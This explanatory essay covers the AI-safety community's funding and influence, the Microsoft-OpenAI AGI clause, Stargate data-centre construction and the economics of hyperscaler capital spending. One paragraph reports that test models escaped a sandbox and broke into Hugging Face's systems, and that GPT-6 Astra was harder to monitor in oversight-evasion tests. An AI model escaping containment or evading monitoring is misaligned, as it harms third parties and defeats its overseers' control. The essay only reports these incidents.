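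The paper illustrates the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and humanity's future, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Then she notices that the community that led her into this career is also shaping what companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

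Donors made such a career possible. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums through the Future Fund, the grant-making body linked to his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but the community continued. Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

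Some of the money from such donors pays for training. Applications to the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Graduates can look for work at AI companies or at non-profits such as METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. People move between these organisations, AI companies and government. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. It hired from the AI companies and from funding and careers organisations tied to effective altruism. Christiano became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. David Krueger, who expects superhuman AI to kill everybody unless people stop building it, was research director at Britain's AI Security Institute.

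These grants are small by AI industry standards. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). That is more than sixty times Coefficient Giving's total, though the total covers only one donor and a shorter period. If the network gained unusual influence, it probably did so more by training people for jobs that few others had prepared for than by outspending anyone.

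The network's supporters can say that it prepared early for real problems. Krueger says most academics considered the work "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in the network had already been working on control and monitoring for years when, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Axios reported, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether the model could evade oversight.

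Critics say this community secured influence for its own beliefs. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worries that lobbyists who tell policymakers how AI might one day kill everyone draw attention away from harms such as inequality. The network also makes it easy for members to avoid hostile reviewers. Many publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, and researchers who want to join its more selective offshoot have to win the trust of existing members, even if they work on AI alignment for a living. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the failures of ape-language research fifty years ago. They argue that concerned researchers may read too much into behaviour that seems to confirm their fears.

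Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* shows that Ahmed and colleagues published their study in a special issue openly critical of the AI industry's power. The study's main limit, though, is that it explains how beliefs spread, not whether they are true, and true beliefs also need forums, salaries and students. Transformer's criticism carries some extra weight because it reflects badly on the magazine's main funder.

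The incidents of 2026 suggest the supporters were right that keeping capable AI systems under control was a real problem and that having people work on it early was useful. They don't confirm the much larger claim that AGI will probably destroy humanity. Nor do they refute Law's complaint about what policymakers neglected in the meantime.

### Is belief in AGI like a conspiracy theory?

Heaven goes further than most critics and calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory", perhaps the most consequential one of our time. He argues that, like a conspiracy theory, the idea of AGI is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, promises a better future to those who uncover a hidden truth, and offers salvation from the horrors of the world.

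The flexibility is the easiest of these to document. GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, and Heaven reports that they pushed back their dates for AGI without doubting that it was coming. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University, compares this to People Unlimited, an Arizona community he studied earlier whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong. Heaven's example of hidden truths is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page manifesto by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. Heaven reads it as dividing people into those who see what is coming and those who don't.

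Heaven concedes that the analogy with conspiracy theories isn't perfect and says he doesn't mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results". The most obvious mismatch is that conspiracy theories usually accuse a powerful group of hiding something, while AI companies announce their plans at press briefings. Heaven suggests that the puppet masters may be the people who promote AGI, since they profit from the belief. But people can profit from promoting a belief without conspiring. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, gives Heaven the more ordinary explanation that the technology industry has a long habit of overpromising and the public keeps believing it.

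The comparison can also be applied to skeptics. Krueger told Heaven that the real article of faith is the belief that AGI won't happen. Moving a predicted date after a disappointment can be reasonable if there is progress toward the goal, as when a bridge is late but still getting longer. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen steeply since Heaven's article appeared in October 2025, while the immortals of Arizona had no such record to point to. Heaven's comparison is more useful as a description of how some people hold the belief than as evidence about whether it is true.

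### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI put the idea of AGI into a contract. On July 22, 2019, OpenAI announced an investment from Microsoft and said it needed a lot of money for computing power. To cover the cost, it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Building a product was the more obvious option, but OpenAI thought that would change its focus. Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

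For OpenAI, such a clause made the deal consistent with its mission, because it could take a large company's money and still keep the final product from that company. The risk to Microsoft may have seemed remote in 2019. The arrangement was awkward, though, because OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived, and the definition in its charter left plenty of room to argue about when that had happened.

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported a much narrower test, based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns, and the caps totaled about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI's systems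 could generate that much profit.

Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* cites this test as an example of definitions that suit the economic arrangements of the people who write them. That seems right. The test makes sense as a way to protect an investor, but it is an odd test of intelligence, because a mediocre system with a monopoly might pass it when a brilliant one facing fierce price competition never would. It is also somewhat less exact than the dollar figure suggests. According to The Information, the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, so someone would have had to judge whether they were capable before the profits were made.

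The companies changed the arrangement on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, leaving Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments would still continue only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights would be exclusive only until AGI, and the same limit applied to its role as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

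OpenAI would still have gained from declaring AGI, since it could then have stopped sharing revenue and worked with other cloud providers. Having an outside panel of experts check the claim was therefore valuable to Microsoft. But Microsoft's announcement left out who would choose the experts, what definition of AGI they would apply and how sure they would have to be.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still stood, writing that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." Outsiders' only source for what that definition might be was The Information's report on the 2023 agreement. It is not publicly known whether the $100 billion test was still in force.

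The trigger lasted another two months. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but the total would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Microsoft would also stop paying OpenAI a revenue share, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

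The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Foley read it the same way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September, saying that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract.

| Terms | Who or what would decide | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No public test | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
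| 2023, as reported | Whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, then an expert panel verifies | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods would end, but the main licence would not |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The change seems to have had much more to do with cloud services than with AGI. OpenAI wanted to offer its products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this would breach their contract, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. OpenAI mentioned "greater predictability" in its announcement, and dropping a clause that could end years of payments on a disputed verdict was an obvious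 way to get it.

Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" about four months after the amendment. His statement would probably not have triggered the October 2025 process, which began with a declaration by OpenAI, because he was giving only a personal view, as Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The timing is consistent with his feeling free to speak because the clause had been removed, but Astra was also the most capable model OpenAI had ever released, which could be enough to explain his enthusiasm.

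If the October terms had still applied and OpenAI had formally declared AGI, a panel using the charter definition would have had to explain how a system could outperform people at most valuable work while falling short of professionals on most of the Remote Labor Index. A panel using the reported profit test would have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings, which requires expertise in accounting more than in AI. The same model could have failed one test and passed the other, so the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusivity could have depended on which test the contract contained.

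Contracts often use vague terms, such as "reasonable efforts" or "material" harm, which mostly work because courts have decided many cases about them. AGI had no such history, and the experts who might have advised a court disagree about what the term means. Microsoft and OpenAI first tied their terms to a sum of money, then to a panel's decision, and finally to calendar dates and a cap. The dates are the easiest to enforce, but they have nothing to do with AGI. When Brockman announced the new era, the percentage of its revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft did not change.

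## What has been built, and how much of it rests on AGI?

A report that a company "is building" a data centre can refer to any of four stages. An announced project is only a stated plan. A contracted project has signed agreements for the land, power, money or finished capacity, usually with conditions. A project under construction has crews working on the site, and an operating one has customers using its chips. Projects can fail at any stage, so a total that combines all four will be much larger than the capacity usable today.

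Announcements are the least reliable guide to what has been built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for a share of the power supply without firm plans to build. The later stages are easier to check. The chips in a large data centre give off so much heat that each site needs massive chillers, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, explains how researchers can spot these in satellite images and compare them with permits. Epoch AI's estimates are probably the best public record of which AI data centres exist.

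### One site, stage by stage

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. The other initial funders were the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI promised to "begin deploying $100 billion immediately" and said work was already under way in Texas.

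Work on Stargate's flagship site began well before OpenAI announced the project. Crews started clearing land in Abilene in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. DatacenterDynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* said the Texas site was probably an existing Oracle project, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe.

Some of the contracts came later still. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* dates $11.6 billion of debt and equity for Abilene to May 2025. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June, and the first of eight buildings was fully operational by about the end of September. It had 103 megawatts of power for computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting. A second building followed in December.

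Even with satellite images, it can be hard to tell when a building is operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but Epoch AI noticed fewer cars parked beside them than beside the first two and suspected that they were not yet fully running. In mid-April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) nevertheless put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Oracle then posted that 0.2 gigawatts were in use, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts the next day.

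On September 10, Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, totaling 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, which would bring the site to 824 megawatts at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Nobody has confirmed that those two buildings are running. Epoch AI assumes that Building 8 would take seven months to go from a similar state to full operation, as Building 3 did.

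Operating sites can also go offline, as Abilene did for days at a time in its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information cited in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe built the site's first two buildings in 12 months, and Cleanview, which tracks data centre projects, had not measured a faster build. But it found that Stargate's sites take longer to build and cost more than those of OpenAI's competitors.

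### How much of the $500 billion exists?

Abilene's estimated $31.2 billion is about 6% of $500 billion, and by November 2026 more than 21 of the 48 months had passed. The estimate somewhat understates the partners' spending because Epoch AI adds the cost of a building only once it is operating. It excludes any money they have already spent on steel, foundations and chip orders at other sites.

Stargate had seven US sites in April 2026. The table gives their planned total power, including cooling, so Abilene is listed at 1.2 gigawatts here, while the 824 megawatts given above is IT power only.

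| Site | Planned total power (GW) | Latest visible progress | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered, the other two probably running (November 2026) | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Steel frames for three buildings (April 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Structural work on the main buildings (June 2026) | Late 2028 |
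| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Frame and roofing on the first building (March 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations (February 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations (March 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some cleared land (February 2026) | Unknown |

The label "under construction" covers a wide range of activity here, and the Michigan project has two possible start dates. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, reported the groundbreaking in June, three months after a satellite had photographed foundation work.

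Epoch AI estimates the costs of three of the unfinished sites at $53.0 billion (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*), $66.3 billion (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*) and $32.5 billion (*OpenAI Stargate Milam*). Adding Abilene brings the total to $183 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, all seven sites would cost roughly $270 billion, a little over half of what the partners announced.

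The partners' own figures are higher than Epoch AI's. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025) reports that in September 2025 they had planned nearly 7 gigawatts and $400 billion of investment, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. They may be counting power plants or later generations of chips that Epoch AI leaves out, or their figures may be too high. The $16 billion for Michigan, by contrast, is less than half of what Epoch AI's rate implies for a site that size, so it probably excludes most of the chips.

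There is also no single set of accounts that gives the answer. In February 2026, The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the joint venture had stalled because the partners disagreed. Building continued under separate deals, with Oracle owning the chips at most sites and SoftBank at two. "Stargate" is now more a brand for OpenAI's data centres than the company announced in 2025.

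The $500 billion plan could still succeed. Epoch AI judged in April that it was "more than pure ambition" and that the builders had time to finish by 2029. But plans can change after construction starts. OpenAI had meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site.

OpenAI's largest lease is at an earlier stage than any of these sites. On August 17, 2026, it signed a 20-year lease at a former uranium-processing plant in Pike County, Ohio. News reports called this a 10-gigawatt campus, but OpenAI (2026) put the computing capacity at about 8 gigawatts. The larger figure seems to come from the power supply, since *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed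 Data Center Development* (Nelson) cites a New York Times report that the campus could cost as much as $500 billion, the same as all of Stargate.

The lease is a real but conditional contract. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available. The first 800 megawatts should be available in 2028 and the last in 2032, if the permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing all come through.

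### What the largest companies are spending

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. That was 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. The four companies' capex guidance for the whole of 2026 totals $720 billion to $740 billion.

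Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also made $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026), *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, which cites Alphabet's 10-Q, the quarterly report that US-listed companies file with the financial regulator. The figure was $811 billion three months earlier, according to Chang (2026), *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. The contracts cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, and some of the hardware is stock that Google will sell to other companies. Because the total includes these items and is spread over many years, it is not a construction budget and cannot be added to this year's capex.

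Published totals for the AI build-out vary widely, partly because analysts count different companies. Analysts at TrendForce expect capex of $957 billion in 2026. Their total is over $200 billion more than the four companies' guidance because it includes Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. They forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

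Capex figures also differ, less obviously, in whether they include finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company uses an asset for most of its useful life and pays in instalments, much as if it had bought the asset on credit. Fitzgerald includes these leases in Amazon's quarterly figure, but Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for the year covers only cash capex. Ordinary leases may never appear as capex for the tenant. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

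Adding Oracle's capex to OpenAI's commitments also counts the chips at Abilene twice, because Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. Some capex has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's capex in the quarter, and the rest went to its other operations.

These companies do seem to be turning most of their money into buildings. After claims spread widely that half of the US data centres due in 2026 were late or cancelled, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a rebuttal. *Stop saying half of 2026 US datacenter* reported that over six months the firm's forecast of year-end capacity had moved by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its forecasts, but Microsoft's experience is consistent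 with this. In October, Microsoft cut its expected capex by $5 billion, about 3%, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The rebuttal doesn't show that phantom projects will open, since a forecast can stay steady if the forecaster never expected them to.

### Power, grids and parts

Epoch AI's directory covers 99 of the largest AI data centres, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI compares this with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Gigawatts measure how much power a site can draw at one moment. Because of idle time and maintenance, these sites typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so they would use about 110 to 140 terawatt-hours over a full year.

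Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) reports that data centres of every kind, including those that handle email and online shopping, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that their use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more than the grid can now support, and the IEA expects that some of those projects will never be built.

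Builders can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, and there are plans to do this with natural gas at at least three of the seven Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects this to save time and raise costs. A list of announced projects, read as a forecast, will probably overstate both electricity demand and AI capacity.

### The case that ordinary demand is enough

Cloud customers are already buying a lot of computing. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure also slightly more than doubled. Investors sold the stock anyway, but the analyst Luke Lango said Alphabet had "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem".

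Alphabet had a backlog of $567.7 billion in sales that customers had signed for but it had yet to book as revenue. According to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), existing cloud customers had used over 50% more in the previous quarter than they had committed to. Amazon expects AWS revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Its executives told analysts that customers who spend on AI also buy more of its ordinary services, such as storage and networking.

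Fitzgerald also counts how often each company's executives mention superintelligence to investors. Amazon's and Google's executives did not mention it on their third-quarter calls. That is suggestive, but a count of one word is weak evidence, because executives may believe in AGI and still prefer to talk to shareholders about sales.

What happened to the extra land at Abilene is better evidence, because it involved a decision and not just words. When OpenAI gave up its expansion, Microsoft, which has a large cloud business, took the site within weeks. Microsoft has its own AI ambitions, so this doesn't prove that AGI was irrelevant, but it suggests that the capacity was worth having for a company whose plans differed from OpenAI's.

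### The case that AGI matters

Some of the largest builders say they are building towards AGI or beyond it. In the Stargate announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that they looked forward to developing "AI—and in particular AGI" and called the project critical to that goal. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres such as Prometheus and Hyperion to create "superintelligence" (Fortune, *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers*, 2025). Stargate's Abilene site and Meta's Prometheus are now the third and fourth largest AI data centres by power in Epoch AI's directory.

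The same companies also give ordinary reasons. Sam Altman said at Abilene in September 2025 that the finished site would not be enough "to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". Meta's remarks to investors in October 2026 were about making Muse, its AI model family, at least ten times cheaper to run and eventually profitable. OpenAI said it needed the Ohio lease for "frontier training and growing demand for our products", and mentioned AGI only near the end, as part of its mission. Most of that announcement was about jobs, water and electricity bills, since its main audience was the people of southern Ohio. Companies choose their reasons to suit their listeners, so we can't tell from their statements, whether visionary or sober, what motivated them.

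Signed orders are stronger evidence than speeches, but some of the hyperscalers' orders come from AI labs. Epoch AI lists the second-largest site in its directory, in New Carlisle, as Amazon's data centre for Anthropic, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene. Oracle needn't believe in AGI to want a contract with OpenAI. But OpenAI has said that it will pay for the Ohio campus partly with "capital raised from investors", and some of those investors may be betting on AGI. Orders that depend on investors' belief in AGI can therefore look like ordinary demand in a cloud company's accounts. Alphabet's backlog figure doesn't show how much of the $567.7 billion comes from customers like these.

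### Would they have built it anyway?

Some of this spending would have happened without the idea of AGI. Companies would still be moving their records and software to the cloud, Google would still need servers for search, and Amazon would still need warehouses. Demand for today's AI models in programming and office work doesn't depend on AGI either, because customers pay for what those models do now. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four hyperscalers spent about $250 billion in 2024, before the recent surge. That figure doesn't show what they would have spent in 2026 without AGI, because ordinary demand has grown since then and some of the 2024 money was already going into AI.

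Belief in AGI may also have led companies to spend sooner. A company that expects to need a data centre for ordinary customers by 2032 might build it by 2028 because it thinks much more capable systems are close, or because its rivals think so. Chipmakers faced similar pressure to keep pace with Moore's law. Amazon's executives conceded in October that it might be "more convenient" to spread the investment over 25 years, but said they had to move faster to take the opportunity. They were talking about demand for cloud services, however, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is rushing to win customers or to reach AGI.

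Only AGI, or something close to it, would justify some of the spending. The most likely examples are very large training sites and long leases for capacity that no current customer has asked for. The later phases of the Ohio campus may be one such case. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover losses of up to $105 billion if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site. A replacement tenant came forward quickly at Abilene, but the parties in Ohio evidently didn't want to rely on finding one. Still, any developer might ask for a guarantee on a project this big with a single tenant, and OpenAI could use the whole campus to serve ChatGPT users if its growth continues. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that Nvidia's support covers an initial 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on about 3.75 more, so part of the arrangement can still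 depend on later developments.

The four stages of a project are therefore a rough guide to how much it depends on AGI. An operating data centre usually has users already. One that will open in 2032 depends on a guess about demand by then, and belief in AGI can influence that guess more. By this reasoning, most of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026 probably falls into the first two groups, which are spending that would have happened anyway and spending that competition or belief in AGI brought forward. The spending that needs AGI is more likely to be among the contracts and announcements for later years.

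Nobody can turn that judgment into percentages, because companies report what they bought but not why. Alphabet disclosed that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, but a server bought for AGI research is the same as one bought for a bank. Owners can also switch servers and data centres between training new models and answering customers' questions, whatever they were built for.

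How much rests on AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. An AI system that did most freelance jobs well could bring in enormous revenue and still fail the well-educated-adult test because it could not store new memories. An investor counting on such a system would need rapid progress but not AGI in that sense, though under a looser definition the same investment would depend entirely on AGI.

Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much of their computing goes to training new models and how much to serving customers. Spending on AGI would still be hard to separate from spending on current products, because many paying customers use models that OpenAI trained while pursuing AGI.

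## Can the spending pay off without AGI, and who loses if it cannot?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in October 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, a Guardian article from January 2026, also quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who disagrees. Evans expects generative AI to change advertising, search and software so much that the money could be well spent even if no one reaches AGI. He compared the sums with oil and gas extraction, which costs about $600 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers now plan to spend more than that, but he is still right that an industry can support investment on this scale if enough people buy what it produces.

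Cahn's claim is hard to test as worded, because it depends on what counts as AGI. His firm, Sequoia Capital, has since published *2026*, an essay subtitled "This is AGI". Its example is an agent that a founder asks to find a new employee. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn and, when those prove uninformative, looks for good conference speakers instead. If that is AGI, the industry has already met Cahn's condition, but calling the agent AGI does not increase what data centres earn. It is more useful to ask how much cash the spending has to bring in, and whether customers are likely to provide it.

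### What one year of spending has to earn

A company that buys a server has to recover the price, plus a return for whoever put up the money, before the server wears out or becomes obsolete. If the cash arrives in equal yearly amounts, the amount needed is:

Annual cash needed = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here C is the cost, r is the required yearly return and n is the asset's life in years. "Cash" means revenue minus running costs such as electricity, staff and repairs. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage.

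The combined midpoint of the four hyperscalers' capex guidance for 2026 is $730 billion. According to Fitzgerald, Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment, about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending, generally last six years, and that its data centres last between seven and 40. If all four companies divide their spending as Google does, their buildings last 20 years, and investors want a 10% annual return, the servers and networking equipment would cost $474.5 billion and have to bring in about $109 billion a year. The buildings would cost $255.5 billion and have to bring in about $30 billion a year, for a total of about $139 billion a year.

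| Server life | Cash needed each year | New yearly revenue needed, if half remains after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $139 billion | $278 billion |
| 4 years | $180 billion | $359 billion |
| 3 years | $221 billion | $442 billion |

How long the servers last matters much more than the cost of capital. Cutting their life from six years to three adds $82 billion a year, while raising the required return from 7% to 10% adds only about $15 billion. Six years is an accounting estimate, and nobody yet knows how long the chips of 2026 will stay useful. A chip that still works after three years can lose its customers if newer chips do the same job with much less electricity. It then becomes a stranded asset, one that loses most of its value before its owner has recovered the cost. Buildings and grid connections are at less risk because they can be reused for the next generation of chips.

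The estimate is rough because Google's split may not apply to Amazon, which also pays for warehouses, and some of the $730 billion is unrelated to AI. The formula also assumes that cash starts arriving in the first year, but a data centre can take two years to build, so the true requirement is somewhat higher.

### What customers pay now

The three big cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Five tech giants report earnings, three with negative free cash flow* (Wang, 2026, in Chinese) gives $46.0 billion for Amazon's AWS, up 39% from a year earlier, and $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure, up 48%. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion, up 103%. At that rate, the three would take in about $440 billion a year, $157 billion more than at their third-quarter 2025 rate.

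If half of that extra $157 billion remained after running costs, it would provide about $79 billion, well short of $139 billion. Half is a fairly cautious assumption. AWS and Google Cloud had operating profits of 39% and 36% of revenue, even after deducting depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment losing its value, which the formula counts separately.

The comparison is also unfair to the companies because they earned the $157 billion largely with equipment from earlier years, when they were spending less. The equipment they bought in 2026 will bring in most of its revenue from 2027 onward. If the three businesses grew at the same combined rate for another year, they would add about $245 billion in yearly revenue, or about $122 billion after running costs. That would nearly cover the bill if servers last six years, but would fall about $100 billion a year short if they last three.

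Cloud revenue doesn't have to cover all of the spending. Meta, which accounts for $135 billion to $145 billion of the planned capex, earns its return mostly by selling better-targeted advertising. Its quarterly revenue grew 26% from a year earlier, to $64.6 billion, though it is hard to tell how much of that growth came from AI. But some of the cloud revenue is less secure than it looks. AI labs such as OpenAI pay part of their computing bills with investors' money, and some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling its own AI chips, which brings in money once instead of every year.

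The spending of 2026 could plausibly pay off without AGI, but that would take another year of very fast growth and servers that stay useful for about as long as the accountants assume.

Cahn was writing about a decade of investment, however, and after six years of spending at the 2026 rate, the companies would need about $834 billion a year. Spending is still rising, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion in 2027 is likely. Amazon's executives believe AWS can reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years, more than five times its current rate. If running costs took half of that, AWS alone would have $500 billion a year left. The executives have an obvious interest in the forecast, but it shows the scale of revenue that success would require. A company selling that much computing would probably be selling AI that does a large share of people's paid work, which would be AGI by some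 definitions and not by others. Cahn therefore has a stronger case for the decade than for 2026, though his argument really requires several times today's revenue.

### Less cash and more debt

Meanwhile, the companies have less cash to spare. The combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's figures. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than it generated, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, partly because late deliveries held down its spending.

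Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital spending equalled 121% of the cash from its operations. The company covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. Yet its operating profit rose 30%. Part of the shortfall came from a European fine and from building up an inventory of chips to sell, neither of which shows that AI data centres lose money. Rijo also reports that Alphabet has commitments of $1.08 trillion, some running past 2031.

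Negative free cash flow is normal for a company in the middle of building something, because it pays for construction years before it collects all the revenue. The credit rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including these four, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. S&P is more concerned about Meta. It changed the outlook on Meta's rating to negative at the end of October and forecast a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027, according to *The figure that explains what so frightens Wall Street* (Padova, 2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Meta's stock had already fallen after earnings that "looked pretty strong at first glance", according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

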